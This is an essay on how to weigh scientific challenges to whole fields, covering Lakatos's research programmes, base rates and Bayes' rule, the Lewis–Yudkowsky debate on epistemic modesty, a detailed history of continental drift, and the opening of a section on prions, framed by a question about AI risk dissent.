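# Scientific challenges to whole fields: which were vindicated, which failed, and what they say about AI risk dissent

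## Challenges to a whole field and challenges to a single claim

Scientific dissent, or disagreement with what most experts in a field accept, can challenge a single claim or much of a field. In the early 1980s two doctors in Perth, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, argued that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers. If they were right, medicine would have to change its account of one disease but could keep almost everything else. When the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener argued in 1912 that the continents move, he was asking geologists to rethink how mountains form, why the same fossils lie on both sides of an ocean, and how the Earth's crust behaves.

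Outsiders usually cannot check claims like these, but they can see roughly how much the dissenter thinks the experts have wrong. Whether that should affect their judgment depends on how experts err. A sweeping challenge deserves much less credence than a narrow one if experts make mistakes on single points but are almost never wrong about a whole field. But if whole fields are sometimes wrong, the size of a challenge is a poor reason to dismiss it. The same question now arises with artificial intelligence, where experts disagree about whether advanced systems could cause a catastrophe, and people on either side can point to past dissenters who resemble them.

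### What would have to go

The scope of a challenge is how much of a discipline's accepted knowledge would have to change if the dissenter were right. The philosopher Imre Lakatos, whose terms are useful for describing scope, argued in the radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience* (1973) that the unit of scientific achievement is a research programme rather than an isolated hypothesis. Each programme has a hard core, the few ideas that its workers refuse to give up, and a protective belt of lesser assumptions that connect the core to observations. In Newton's programme, the core is the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. The belt includes the masses and positions of the planets and the way the atmosphere bends light.

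Core and belt together imply that a planet will appear at a certain spot in the sky. If it does not, some part of the core or belt is false, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* explains, logic alone does not settle which part. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path in the nineteenth century, astronomers changed the belt. They supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and in 1846 they found Neptune. Mercury also strayed, but astronomers found no unknown planet to explain it, and Einstein's theory of gravitation eventually replaced the core. Because the two anomalies looked much alike, an anomaly alone cannot show how broad a challenge is; that depends on the explanation the dissenter offers.

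Bus passengers can challenge a timetable in either way. One might say that the 8.15 really leaves at 8.20, which casts doubt on only that entry. Another might say that the company reorganised its routes in the spring, and if the timetable at the stop describes a service that no longer runs, no one can rely on any of it.

A whole-field challenge would force a discipline to give up or reinterpret much of what it accepts, while a single-claim challenge would change one accepted claim and leave most of the discipline alone. Many cases fall in between, and Lakatos's scheme does not map onto disciplines perfectly. In lecture slides, Godfrey-Smith (2020) distinguished change inside a research programme from change in the collection of programmes that make up a field. In a field with several rival programmes, a dissenter can reject the hard core of one and find that researchers in the others already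 agree.

The scope of a challenge can't be judged from the challenger's confidence, credentials or manners. A person can be certain of a narrow claim and tentative about a broad one. Peter Duesberg, who denied that HIV causes AIDS, was an eminent molecular biologist, but he was disputing a single causal claim. Scope also differs from practical importance, since an error about the cause of one disease can kill a great many people while barely changing what the textbooks say.

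### Being right and being accepted

A dissenter is vindicated when later evidence shows that their core claim was right. Winning followers or official support is not enough. Lakatos argued that whether a theory is valuable or pseudoscientific does not depend on how many people believe it. Nor does official support make a theory correct. When the Soviet Communist Party declared Mendelian genetics pseudoscientific in the late 1940s, the agronomist Trofim Lysenko won a complete victory over the geneticists, but his claims were still wrong.

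Scientists can also accept a theory long before they confirm one of its predictions. Copernicus published his sun-centred astronomy in 1543. If the Earth moves round the sun, nearby stars should appear to shift slightly against distant ones over the year, but astronomers could not measure this shift until 1838. By then, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they had long treated the theory as established on other grounds. The Catholic Church banned the theory in 1616 and lifted the ban in 1820. How long Copernicus's theory took to be vindicated depends on whether we count to its acceptance by astronomers, the end of the ban or the measurement of the shift.

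Experts may have judged well even if a dissenter is later proved right. Astronomers knew for decades that Mercury's orbit didn't fit Newton's theory, but they kept the theory. Lakatos thought they were right to keep it, given the available alternatives, even though it turned out to be wrong.

A challenger can also be right about the core claim and wrong about the mechanism. Wegener was right that continents move but wrong about what moves them. Copernicus correctly put the Earth in orbit around the Sun, but he wrongly built the orbits out of circles. Very few challengers would count as vindicated if they had to get the mechanism right too. But the core claim has to be fixed in advance, because otherwise a sympathetic historian can always narrow it to the part that turned out to be right.

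With those distinctions in place, the cases that later sections examine fall out roughly like this.

| Scope | Vindicated | Not vindicated |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-field | Continental drift: the continents do move, though not by the forces Wegener proposed | Cold fusion: the table-top nuclear reaction that two chemists announced in 1989 did not survive replication |
| Whole-field | Prions: a misfolded protein can transmit disease without any genes | Lysenkoism: Lysenko's account of heredity was false, though the Soviet state enforced it |
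| Whole-field | Neural networks: machines can learn from examples what programmers could not write down as rules | |
| Single-claim | Ulcers: a bacterium is a main cause of them | AIDS: HIV does cause it, contrary to what Duesberg argued |

Some of these placements are open to dispute. Prions contradicted a principle held throughout biology, that infection needs genetic material, but accepting them left most of biology unchanged, so a reader could fairly move them down a row. Neural networks are hard to place because critics and enthusiasts disagreed about what machines could be built to do, which is partly an engineering question, and success at a task does not settle whether networks resemble minds. A small community still works on cold fusion and would reject its place in the table. Denying that HIV causes AIDS is broader than it looks, because it also means rejecting other findings, such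 as the evidence that drugs aimed at the virus keep patients alive.

The table can't be used to estimate how often challenges to whole fields succeed. It lists three successes and two failures because people remember Wegener but have forgotten the hundreds of others who wrote to geologists with a new theory of the Earth.

### Base rates and Bayes' rule

Estimating the odds that a challenge is right requires a base rate, the share of challenges in some stated class that turned out right. *In defence of epistemic modesty* (Gregory Lewis, 2017) gives an example from outside science. Your mother plans to make easy money by day-trading shares and wants to bet against Google. You could argue with her about Google, or you could point out that most people who try day-trading make little and ask why she expects to be an exception. The second reply starts from the record of the group she would be joining.

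The group is called the reference class, and somebody has to choose it. The day-trader could be classed as an amateur, as a retired accountant who day-trades, or as a person who has spotted something odd in one company's accounts, and each class may have a different record. Wegener was likewise a challenger of geology, a meteorologist writing outside his subject, and a scientist with a large body of fossil evidence. Lewis concedes in a footnote that such choices leave room for fudging, because someone who knows how a historical case ended can pick the class that gives the right answer.

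A base rate is only a start. Evidence about the particular case should move it, and Bayes' rule gives the amount. In its odds form the rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the new evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

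Another of Lewis's domestic examples fits the formula, though the numbers here are invented. You believe the council collects the bins on Thursday, and you are 90% sure it does not collect on Tuesday, so the prior odds on Tuesday are 1 to 9. On Tuesday morning you find that all your neighbours have put their bins out. You would see this perhaps 80% of the time if Tuesday is collection day, and perhaps 2% of the time if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 80 divided by 2, or 40, so the posterior odds are 40 to 9, a probability of about 82%, and it makes sense to put your bin out. But if your neighbours leave their bins on the pavement all week, you are equally likely to see them there whether or not Tuesday is collection day, so the ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same.

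For dissent, the base rate gives the prior odds that the dissenter is right. The likelihood ratios have to come from markers, which are features visible before a dispute is settled that might show whether the dissenter is right. A marker counts in a dissenter's favor if it is more common among dissenters who are right than among those who are wrong, and against them if it is less common. It is not enough that famous vindicated scientists had it, because dissenters who were wrong may have had it just as often.

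The prior can outweigh everything else. Lewis puts the probability that anyone has ever observed cold fusion at about one in 100,000, partly because communities of believers in non-existent effects are familiar and this one looks like them. To reach even odds, someone who starts with that prior needs evidence about 100,000 times more probable if cold fusion is real than if it is not. Disputes over sweeping challenges are largely about whether a prior that low is justified.

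### How far to follow the experts

Lewis's essay defends a strong form of epistemic modesty, the view that people should mostly follow the beliefs of the relevant experts and give little extra weight to their own judgment. His central argument appeals to the symmetry between two people, Adam and Beatrice, who are equally good at identifying trees and have shared all their evidence. Adam thinks the probability that a certain tree is an oak is 0.8, and Beatrice thinks it is 0.4. An onlooker who knows only this has no reason to favour either of them and should say 0.6. Adam and Beatrice know everything the onlooker knows, so they should say 0.6 too. Adam has no reason to give his opinion extra weight just because it is his own.

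The argument gets stronger with more people. If their errors are independent, the expected error of their average shrinks with the square root of their number, so the average of a hundred people's judgments is about ten times more accurate than one person's. Experts are more reliable still than peers, and Lewis compares an amateur's judgment to a sundial and an expert's to an atomic clock. He also warns against single arguments that seem to refute an expert position. A panel of 38 economists split fairly evenly on whether the minimum wage would reduce jobs for low-skilled workers, though they presumably knew the introductory economics that can make it look obviously harmful.

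Scientists can still research unpopular ideas. Lewis distinguishes between what a person believes from their own reading of the evidence and what they believe after also weighing other people's views. A scientist can work for years on an idea they find convincing while admitting that, all things considered, the consensus is more likely to be right. Lewis also thinks that dissenters who overrate their new evidence are wrong more often than right, which needs to be checked separately against the historical record.

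Eliezer Yudkowsky, a decision theorist who works on AI, takes the other side of the dispute in his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*. In its opening chapter, *Inadequacy and Modesty*, he asks what would happen to an error if somebody noticed it. In the stock market, a trader who spots a mispriced share makes money by trading on it, which corrects the price, so errors that outsiders can see do not last. At a central bank, one committee sets the policy, its members earn no bonus if the economy does well, and an outsider who spots a mistake can neither profit from it nor fix it. The mistake can therefore persist even when many economists know about it. Scott Aaronson draws the same distinction in *Review of “Inadequate Equilibria,” by Eliezer Yudkowsky*. He writes that a blogger could plausibly be right against the Bank of Japan, but not about the price of IBM shares or an easy proof of a famous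 open problem in computer science.

Yudkowsky's own example is the Bank of Japan. He had read economists' blogs and concluded that the bank was creating too little money. In 2013 a new governor began to create much more, and Yudkowsky reports that the economy immediately grew 2.3% in real terms, after a downward trend.

The evidence is weaker than that suggests. Hausman and Wieland (2015), two economists assessing the policy for Brookings, found that it weakened the yen and raised share prices but had muted effects elsewhere. Growth averaged 0.9% a year from the end of 2012 to mid-2015, and inflation stayed well below the 2% target. This could mean that the policy disappointed, or that Japan never fully applied it. Matthew Barnett, in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, argues that the mistake undermines a key point of the book. A commenter under the original chapter doubted that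 Japan had much of a problem to begin with: between 1992 and 2007 its output per working-age adult grew 1.4% a year, against 2.0% in the United States.

Even if Yudkowsky was right about Japan, the example is narrow, because he used standard macroeconomics to criticise one institution's policy rather than the field. Nobel laureates agreed with him. Another commenter pointed out that a modest person could have reached the same verdict by trusting economists with good track records over a committee with bad incentives. Yudkowsky does not claim to have out-thought the field either. In a later chapter, *Living in an Inadequate World*, he says that siding with the right expert in an existing dispute takes far less work than making an original contribution, just as picking the winner among four distance runners is easier than winning the race.

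The economist Robin Hanson disagrees on this point in *Why Be Contrarian?*, his review of the book. He accepts that institutions fail and that individuals can sometimes do better by going round them, for instance by buying index funds when advisers recommend active investment. But he argues that this doesn't mean readers can tell which of two disputing experts is right. To do that, they would need to be better judges than the experts, and Hanson finds little evidence in the book that the signs Yudkowsky relies on, such as knowing about cognitive biases, identify better judges. That seems right, and it means that Yudkowsky explains well why errors survive but much less well how to recognise them.

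### Whether wider scope should lower the odds

A simple argument for giving a challenge less credence as its scope grows is that a broader challenge requires more accepted claims to be wrong. In the timetable example, if each line has a one in ten chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, the chance that three given lines are all wrong is one in a thousand, and the chance for thirty lines is negligible.

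However, errors in a field can share a cause. Suppose that one line in ten is still wrong on average, but half of that risk comes from a one in twenty chance that the company reorganised its routes and forgot to replace the sheet, which would make every line wrong. The chance that three given lines are all wrong is now about one in twenty, fifty times what it was before, and the chance for thirty lines is about the same. A passenger who says that the whole sheet is wrong only has to be right that it is out of date.

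Lakatos's hard core is a good candidate for such a shared cause, since everything in a programme depends on it and its workers are reluctant to question it. Shared error also weakens the case for averaging opinions. If a hundred geologists all learned that continents stay put, their average opinion on that point will be no better than one geologist's. It is also harder to find somebody to consult, because the assumptions in question are held by the people who know the subject best. Lewis discusses the case of explosives experts in the early 1940s, who would probably have denied that a bomb thousands of times more powerful was coming, while the physicists of the Manhattan Project knew otherwise. He advises looking at neighbouring experts and seeing which way opinion moves when the groups talk to each other.

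A claim can never be more probable than another claim it includes. For example, every time on a train timetable can be wrong only if the 8.15 is wrong. But most broad and narrow challenges are not related this way. Wegener's claim that continents move did not include Marshall and Warren's claim that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, so no rule of probability ranks one below the other. The plausibility of a challenge to a whole field depends on whether the field's accepted claims rest on separate evidence or on a common assumption. Anyone challenging a theory that has made many successful predictions must also explain those successes, as Einstein's theory did by giving nearly the same answers as Newton's for most of the solar system.

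A shared cause is easy to invent, too. Lewis recommends asking why the person telling a story about biased experts is less biased than they are, and he is most suspicious of stories so general that they leave the dissenter with no equals. Yudkowsky, who is much friendlier to dissent, gives a similar warning about people who conclude that physicists must be wrong about the Higgs boson because academia is broken. He thinks a proposed cause should be tested separately. For example, American infants were suffering fatal liver damage on a standard intravenous feed while a better one was illegal to sell across state lines. Yudkowsky rejects the cynical explanation that parents do not much care, because some drove for hours every month to fetch the better feed from a hospital in Boston.

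## Continental drift, rejected for half a century and then accepted

When Wegener first lectured on moving continents in 1912, geologists were losing their main explanation for mountains. For much of the nineteenth century they had thought that the Earth was cooling and therefore shrinking. The Austrian geologist Eduard Suess compared the Earth to a drying apple, whose skin wrinkles as it shrinks. He thought parts of the crust had collapsed to form the ocean floors, and that later collapses could flood old land and expose old sea bed. In North America, James Dwight Dana argued that the continents and oceans had formed early and stayed in place, while the crust buckled along the boundaries between them.

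In *Continental Drift*, the historian Naomi Oreskes lists three findings that undid the theory that the Earth was shrinking as it cooled. Geologists mapping the Alps and the Appalachians found that folding had shortened the rock layers by hundreds of miles, far more than a cooling Earth could have shrunk. Surveyors measuring gravity found that mountains have unusually light material beneath them, so they float in denser rock much as icebergs float in water. Because of this balance, which geologists call isostasy, a continent can't simply sink and become ocean floor. Physicists also found that radioactive elements heat the Earth from within, which removed the reason for thinking it was steadily shrinking.

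In 1921 the Harvard geologist Reginald Daly complained of a "bankruptcy in decent theories of mountain-building". Oreskes (2011), in *Plate tectonics*, quotes him to show that geology was ready for a new theory. Most geologists still believed that continents do not move sideways, but they no longer had a good explanation of how mountains form.

### Wegener's evidence

Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass, Pangaea, and had drifted apart by pushing through the ocean floor. Africa and South America began to separate in the Cretaceous period, which ended about 66 million years ago. India broke away from Africa and moved north until it pushed up the Himalayas. Wegener set out the theory in a book in 1915, and the international argument began in earnest when English and French translations appeared in 1924.

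The mapmaker Abraham Ortelius remarked in 1596 that Brazil fits into the west coast of Africa. Wegener noticed the same fit, but a matching outline could be a coincidence, so he checked whether the rocks matched too. *On the origin of continents* (Works in Progress, 2026) describes how the Karoo basin in South Africa lines up with the Paraná basin in South America when the continents are side by side, and how a belt of folded mountains at the Cape continues in Argentina, though the matches are imperfect. Wegener compared this to fitting together the torn edges of a newspaper and finding that the lines of print run across the tear.

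Fossils suggested that Africa and South America were once joined, and when they separated. The two continents shared many plants and animals in the Palaeozoic era, which ended about 250 million years ago, but far fewer after the Cretaceous. Wegener also pointed to living animals such as earthworms, which were unlikely to have crossed an ocean.

Ancient climates were perhaps his best evidence. About 300 million years ago, glaciers left debris in South Africa, Argentina, southern Brazil, India and Australia. If those places had been where they are now, ice would have covered much of the southern hemisphere and reached across the equator into India, yet rocks of the same age in the north record a tropical climate. Works in Progress adds that the oceans do not hold enough water for that much ice. But if the southern continents were close together near the pole, one ice cap of reasonable size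 explains all the debris. Moving continents would also explain why fossil corals are found in places that are now too cold for them, and why rainy Britain has desert sandstones.

Wegener had one direct measurement. Astronomical readings taken in Greenland seemed to show it moving away from Europe at about ten metres a year.

### The objections

Wegener suggested that two forces might move a continent, the pull of the tides and a slight push from the poles towards the equator caused by the Earth's spin. Critics answered that both were far too weak. Lumen Learning's *Developing the Theory* names the British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys among the most outspoken opponents of drift, and his objections had a strong mathematical basis.

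Finding a stronger force would not have been enough. Earthquake waves travel through the Earth's interior as they would through a rigid solid, and a continent cannot plough through solid rock. Critics also thought that continents were softer than the ocean floor, so a continent pushed hard enough to move would crumple first. *Philosophical Interpretations of the Plate Tectonics Revolution*, a review of historians' and philosophers' explanations of the episode, reports the philosopher Rachel Laudan's view that any conceivable mechanism would have conflicted with the physics of the day.

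A rival explanation for the fossils was that animals and plants had spread across land bridges that later sank. Broad bridges conflicted with isostasy, since continental rock is too light to sink, but in 1933 the American geologists Charles Schuchert and Bailey Willis proposed narrow ones, like the Isthmus of Panama. Many geologists accepted the idea. Oreskes calls it ad hoc, because the only evidence for the isthmuses was the fossils they were meant to explain. Works in Progress adds that animals hardy enough to cross a long bridge through several climates should also have spread widely at either end, and the fossil animals had not. The bridges also did not explain the glaciers.

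The Greenland measurement was wrong. When astronomers measured the movement of continents in the 1980s, by timing the arrival of signals from distant quasars at different telescopes, they found rates of 1.5 to 5 centimetres a year. Works in Progress says that Wegener's figure of ten metres a year was a hundred times too high, but on these numbers it was between 200 and nearly 700 times too high. The error was consistent with his mistaken belief that North America and Europe had finally separated in the Quaternary, the latest geological period, which began about 2.6 million years ago. A gap of 1,000 kilometres would open in 100,000 years at ten metres a year, but it takes 40 million years at 2.5 centimetres a year.

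Some critics objected that the theory would overturn too much of geology. At a meeting of American petroleum geologists, R. T. Chamberlin complained that believing Wegener would mean forgetting everything learned in the past seventy years and starting again. He was exaggerating, since geologists could still use the existing maps, fossils and rock sequences after the theory was accepted, but he was right that the challenge was broad. According to Works in Progress, a geology student who travelled from 1925 to 1975 would find the field almost unrecognisable.

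### Whether it was dogma

In what Pellegrini (2019) calls the usual story, Wegener was far ahead of his time but lacked evidence, and geologists accepted drift when the evidence arrived in the 1960s. Textbooks usually add that he had no credible mechanism. In another version, less flattering to the geologists, they closed ranks against an outsider, and some of them were certainly harsh. *100 Years of Drift* (Mountain Mystery, 2016) collects remarks in which Willis called drift a fairy tale and Wegener an advocate rather than an impartial investigator. Ralph Chaney, an expert on fossil plants, treated Wegener's work on ancient climates as amateurish, although Wegener had co-written a leading textbook on the subject.

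Oreskes rejects the textbook explanation, showing that scientists seriously debated mechanisms through the 1920s. They started from isostasy, the idea that continents float on the material beneath them, which implies that this material can flow. Scandinavia was known to be still rising after the ice sheets that had weighed it down melted, so the rock beneath it did flow, at least vertically. Daly suggested that continents slid downhill over a glassy layer. The Irish geologist John Joly thought that radioactive heat periodically melted the rock beneath the continents, allowing weak forces to move them.

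The best proposal came from the British geologist Arthur Holmes in the late 1920s. Rock can behave as a rigid solid when an earthquake shakes it for a few seconds and still flow under a steady push lasting millions of years. Holmes argued that radioactive heat would make the rock of the mantle, the layer beneath the crust, circulate like water in a heated pan. Hot rock would rise under the mid-ocean ridges, spread sideways, dragging the continents along, and then sink at the ocean deeps. His proposal answered the argument from earthquake waves and replaced Wegener's weak forces with a strong one. Oreskes reports that many geologists thought Holmes had found the cause, yet American opposition did not weaken. Holmes had shown only that such currents were possible. Nobody could measure them, so a sceptic could reasonably ask for evidence that they existed.

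Oreskes attributes the American reaction to three commitments. American geologists believed in weighing several hypotheses at once, and they thought Wegener had started with his answer and then looked for support. They also used the present to interpret the past, for instance by inferring a warm climate from the kinds of fossil animals in a rock, and drift threatened such inferences. Their commitment to a particular model of isostasy is the most interesting of the three because it rested on a real success.

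There were two models of isostasy. In John Henry Pratt's model, mountains stand high because their rock is less dense, and the crust reaches the same depth everywhere. In George Airy's, mountains stand high because the crust beneath them is thicker. Two American surveyors, John Hayford and William Bowie, assumed Pratt's uniform depth for convenience and predicted the effects of isostasy across the United States with great precision. Geologists first took this as proof of isostasy in general, and later mistook it for proof of Pratt's model in particular. Colliding continents would squeeze the crust and thicken it in places, which Pratt's model did not allow, so American geologists kept the model and rejected drift.

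The historian Henry Frankel puts more weight on where geologists worked. According to Works in Progress's summary of the first volume of *The Continental Drift Controversy*, he describes a provincial science with no standard way of taking notes, in which geologists trusted evidence from rocks that they or their friends had studied. They could easily dismiss drift if it solved no puzzle in their own area. NCSE's *The Rocky Road to Acceptance, Part 2* makes the same point about Americans, few of whom did research in the southern hemisphere, where the best evidence was. Works in Progress finds Frankel's explanation appealing but notes that he does not say which local problems made the difference.

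The pattern of support fits Frankel's account reasonably well. In Europe, a minority of geologists kept working on drift. In the European colonies and former colonies, supporters were fewer but made up a larger share of the profession. The most important was Alexander du Toit, a South African who travelled to South America to compare the rocks in person and published the results in 1927. American geologists who went to Antarctica often came to support drift too.

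The sociologist John Stewart tested such patterns statistically by comparing geologists' stated attitudes to drift, up to the 1950s, with facts about their careers. Those familiar with southern-hemisphere material were more likely to support drift, as were those trained outside the earth sciences. Those who had already published a lot were more likely to oppose it. Stewart takes the last result to mean that they had invested in the orthodox view, though he admits that his data allow other readings. A geologist with many publications might also have known more about the difficulties with drift.

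*American Intransigence* (2007) disputes the view, common among historians, that Americans turned against Wegener at the petroleum geologists' symposium of 1926, since Americans had already discussed drift extensively by then. It also argues that the symposium papers were too weak to justify rejecting every form of the theory. It is unfair to accuse the critics of "blind dogma", because they had reasons and argued for them. But some of those reasons depended on what had worked in North America, and they did not justify how confidently many Americans dismissed the idea.

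### What changed minds

The first new evidence came from magnetism. When lava cools, magnetic minerals in it record the direction of the Earth's field. The field dips more steeply towards the poles, so the lava also records the latitude at which it formed. In the 1950s British physicists built instruments sensitive enough to read these faint records. P. M. S. Blackett's group in London concluded that England had turned 30 degrees clockwise and moved north, and that India had travelled 7,000 kilometres in the last 80 million years. That is about nine centimetres a year.

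These results assumed that the magnetic pole had stayed in place. A rival group under Keith Runcorn thought that the pole had wandered while the continents stayed fixed. The group plotted the pole's path from European rocks and then from North American rocks. If only the pole had moved, the two paths should have been the same, but they were consistently apart. The paths matched if the Atlantic had once been closed, as Wegener had proposed, and Runcorn changed his mind.

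Most geologists did not accept the magnetic evidence for drift. Many knew little about rock magnetism, and the specialists disagreed. Dan McKenzie, who later helped to develop plate tectonics, thought their caution was reasonable because the method gave a continent's latitude but not its longitude and relied on untested assumptions about the ancient magnetic field. He also thought that long chains of reasoning in the earth sciences are rarely correct.

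The evidence that persuaded most of them came from the sea floor. The United States Navy wanted maps for submarine warfare and paid for nearly 90% of academic oceanography in the 1950s. Surveyors found that the mid-ocean ridges form a single system about 60,000 kilometres long, with frequent earthquakes and a strong flow of heat. They also found no ocean sediment older than about the middle of the Cretaceous, which was hard to explain if the oceans were ancient.

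In 1960 the American geologist Harry Hess suggested that hot rock continually rises at the ocean ridges and forms new sea floor, which moves away on both sides and eventually sinks back at the trenches. In his account, continents ride along with the moving floor rather than plough through it, so one of the strongest objections to Wegener no longer applied. Hess called his paper an essay in "geopoetry", because he had little direct evidence.

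The Earth's magnetic field reverses every few hundred thousand years, and ships had found long stripes of sea floor magnetised in alternating directions. In 1963 Frederick Vine and Drummond Matthews proposed that the stripes record these reversals. Lawrence Morley had the same idea independently, but two journals rejected it. The proposal offered a way to test sea-floor spreading. If new floor forms at a ridge and spreads both ways, the magnetic pattern on one side should mirror the pattern on the other.

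The widths of the stripes matter too. For a steady rate of spreading,

distance from the ridge = speed × age.

For example, if Earth's magnetic field reversed 700,000 years ago and the edge of the central stripe lies 14 kilometres from the ridge, the sea floor on that side is moving at two centimetres a year. Older reversals should appear at distances proportional to their ages.

In 1966 Walter Pitman, at the Lamont observatory in New York, studied a magnetic profile that the research ship *Eltanin* had recorded across the Pacific-Antarctic Ridge. He found that the magnetic stripes on one side of the ridge mirrored those on the other. One colleague protested that the symmetry was too perfect and blamed electrical currents in the mantle. But Frankel points out that the stripes gave the same sequence of magnetic reversals as two unrelated methods. Opponents of drift could not explain the agreement.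 The profile overwhelmed the audience at a geophysicists' meeting that April.

The earthquake evidence came in November. Ridges are broken into segments, with faults running between the ends of neighbouring segments. If each fault had torn a straight ridge in two and was still pulling the pieces apart, the rock on either side would slide in the direction that widens the gap. In 1965 the Canadian geophysicist J. Tuzo Wilson worked out that if new seafloor was spreading from both segments, the rock between them would slide the opposite way, and the segments could stay the same distance apart. He named these transform faults. Lynn Sykes found from earthquake records that the rock moved in the direction Wilson had predicted.

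In 1967 and 1968 McKenzie and Robert Parker, and separately Jason Morgan, turned all this into plate tectonics. They treated the Earth's surface as a set of rigid plates. The mathematician Leonhard Euler had proved that any movement of a rigid piece over a sphere is a rotation about some axis, so the speed of a plate at any point is

speed = ωR sin θ

where ω is the rate of rotation, R is the Earth's radius and θ is the angle between the point and the pole of the rotation. A few measurements along a boundary therefore predict the movement everywhere else on it.

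Ursula Marvin, a geologist and historian of the debate, says American geologists changed their minds between the winter of 1966 and the spring of 1967. Science News' *50 years ago, continental drift began to gain acceptance* reprints an April 1967 report that geologists were still split between those who found the evidence "formidable" and those who did not yet consider it proof. By 1970 acceptance was nearly total, though Jeffreys held out. Corneliussen's *Plate tectonics holds lessons for today's debates about human-induced climate change* quotes Oreskes as saying that Jeffreys's view never changed as the contrary evidence mounted.

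### How much of Wegener survived

Wegener's core claim survived, as did most of the rock, fossil and climate evidence he used for it. He was wrong about the forces that move continents, how fast they move, and the idea that they plough through the sea floor. Holmes came much closer on the cause, though he thought his currents carried continents rather than plates that include both continents and ocean floor.

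The historian Robert Muir Wood gives Wegener too little credit. He thinks drift was a pseudo-scientific hypothesis based on analogy and impression, and that plate tectonics came from other work, such as the study of earthquakes. But Hess, Wilson and Vine all used the idea of drift, and its core claim, that continents move, was correct.

Geologists accepted plate tectonics before they had a complete mechanism for it. Laudan points out that in 1967 they could describe how the plates moved but did not know what force moved them. One of the scientists involved recalls in *The “revolution” of Plate Tectonics* (2019) that they adopted the theory because it accounted so well for their measurements. The lack of a mechanism had made drift harder to believe in the 1920s, but strong enough evidence of movement could outweigh that.

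### What an outsider should have thought in 1930

A well-informed outsider in 1930 could have known that the old theory of mountains had failed and that sunken continents conflicted with isostasy. The glacial debris was much easier to explain if the continents had moved. Du Toit had compared the two coasts in person and found they matched, and Holmes had proposed a cause that was at least physically possible.

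The physicists' objection was serious but not decisive. Laudan notes that geologists accepted isostasy even though it conflicted with the view that the Earth's interior is solid, because the evidence for isostasy was overwhelming. The argument from a solid interior had therefore already been wrong about vertical movement, so it deserved less trust about horizontal movement.

The opponents of drift also had a good case. Most experts rejected drift, and the evidence for it consisted largely of resemblances. Oreskes stressed in a 1988 article how much these depended on the observer, so an outsider could not easily tell whether a geologist who disagreed with du Toit would have seen the same match between his rocks. The only direct measurement of movement, which came from Wegener's own side, was wrong.

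Lewis's advice to see which way opinion moves when groups of experts meet would have helped a little. Geologists who saw the southern rocks tended to move towards drift, although people already drawn to the idea may have been more willing to make the journey. An outsider could reasonably have given drift perhaps a one-in-three chance, far more than most American geologists gave it. Anyone who was confident in 1930 that Wegener was right was partly lucky.

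### Whether ridicule caused the delay

In *Fringe Theories* (2024), the philosopher Laura Gradowski uses drift as an example in arguing for tolerance of fringe ideas. She thinks ridicule kept geologists from important research and so delayed practical benefits, such as a better understanding of where earthquakes and eruptions occur. Few publications on drift appeared between 1930 and 1960, and Vine later wrote that it was as though no self-respecting geologist in the northern hemisphere would risk his reputation on a full-length article about it.

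There is at least one clear case of the attitude she describes. In 1952, while mapping the Atlantic floor at Lamont, Marie Tharp found a valley along the crest of the Mid-Atlantic Ridge, which suggested that the sea floor was splitting apart. According to Crow's *Faultlines in geology*, Tharp's boss dismissed this as "girl talk" at a time when drift was close to heresy.

The usual reply is that the decisive data did not yet exist. McKenzie asked why nobody had proposed plate tectonics fifty years earlier and answered that the evidence was under the sea. Continental rock deforms in complicated ways, while the ocean floor is rigid enough to keep clear magnetic stripes and to confine most earthquakes to narrow lines. Nobody could have seen either pattern in 1930. Geologists would not have had the Navy's money even if they had been more receptive to Wegener, and his supporters in Europe and South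 Africa worked on drift for decades without finding decisive evidence.

Gradowski could reply that scientists find evidence sooner when they are looking for it. The Navy wanted maps for its submarines, and the British physicists began by studying the Earth's magnetic field, so neither set out to test drift. Geologists who took the theory seriously might have pressed for better magnetic instruments before the 1950s, but it is hard to say how much sooner they would have succeeded.

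Her argument is stronger for the years after those instruments existed. By the late 1950s Runcorn had evidence that Europe and North America had moved apart, and most American geologists ignored it until 1966. Some of that was reasonable caution about an unfamiliar method. If ridicule accounts for the rest, it delayed acceptance by several years, but probably not by the whole half-century.

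## Prions, the infectious agents without genes

Biologists accepted infectious proteins much faster than geologists accepted moving continents. In 1982 the American neurologist Stanley Prusiner suggested that a protein without any genes causes scrapie, a fatal brain disease of sheep and goats, and many scientists called the idea heretical. He won the Nobel Prize for it in 1997.

Scrapie gets its name from sheep that itch so badly they scrape off their fleece against fences. They stop eating, waste away and die. European farmers knew by the eighteenth century that the disease was contagious, according to *How an Infection of Sheep Revealed Prion Mechanisms in Alzheimer’s Disease*, and shepherds kept sick animals apart from the flock.

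Two human diseases resemble scrapie. Kuru struck the Fore people of Papua New Guinea, who caught it through ritual cannibalism. Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, or CJD, is a rapid dementia, and its most common form affects about one person in a million each year. In all three diseases, the brain fills with tiny holes until it looks like a sponge. William Hadlow pointed out in 1959 that kuru resembled scrapie, and by 1968 researchers had passed kuru and CJD to chimpanzees by injecting the animals with brain tissue from patients.

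### Why biologists expected a virus

When an injection of infected brain tissue kills an animal, that animal's brain can infect many others, so something in the tissue must multiply. Every organism that biologists had studied multiplies by copying nucleic acid, DNA or RNA, which carries genetic information in the order of its chemical units. Viruses also contain nucleic acid, and viroids, which infect some plants, are bare strands of RNA. Proteins are chains of amino acids that cells build by following instructions in nucleic acid, and nobody knew of a way to copy one protein from another. Researchers therefore assumed that scrapie, kuru and CJD came from "slow viruses", which took months or years to cause symptoms.

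The supposed virus survived heat and formaldehyde, which inactivate most viruses, and it provoked no immune response. In the 1960s the radiobiologist Tikvah Alper and her colleagues found that infected tissue could still infect animals after exposure to ultraviolet light and ionising radiation. Smaller targets are harder for radiation to hit, and Alper's group estimated that the agent was about 90% smaller than the smallest known virus, which left little room for genes. *Viroids, Satellite RNAs and Prions* also describes work by Latarjet and colleagues, who compared the effects of different ultraviolet wavelengths and found a pattern that looked like damage to protein rather than nucleic acid.

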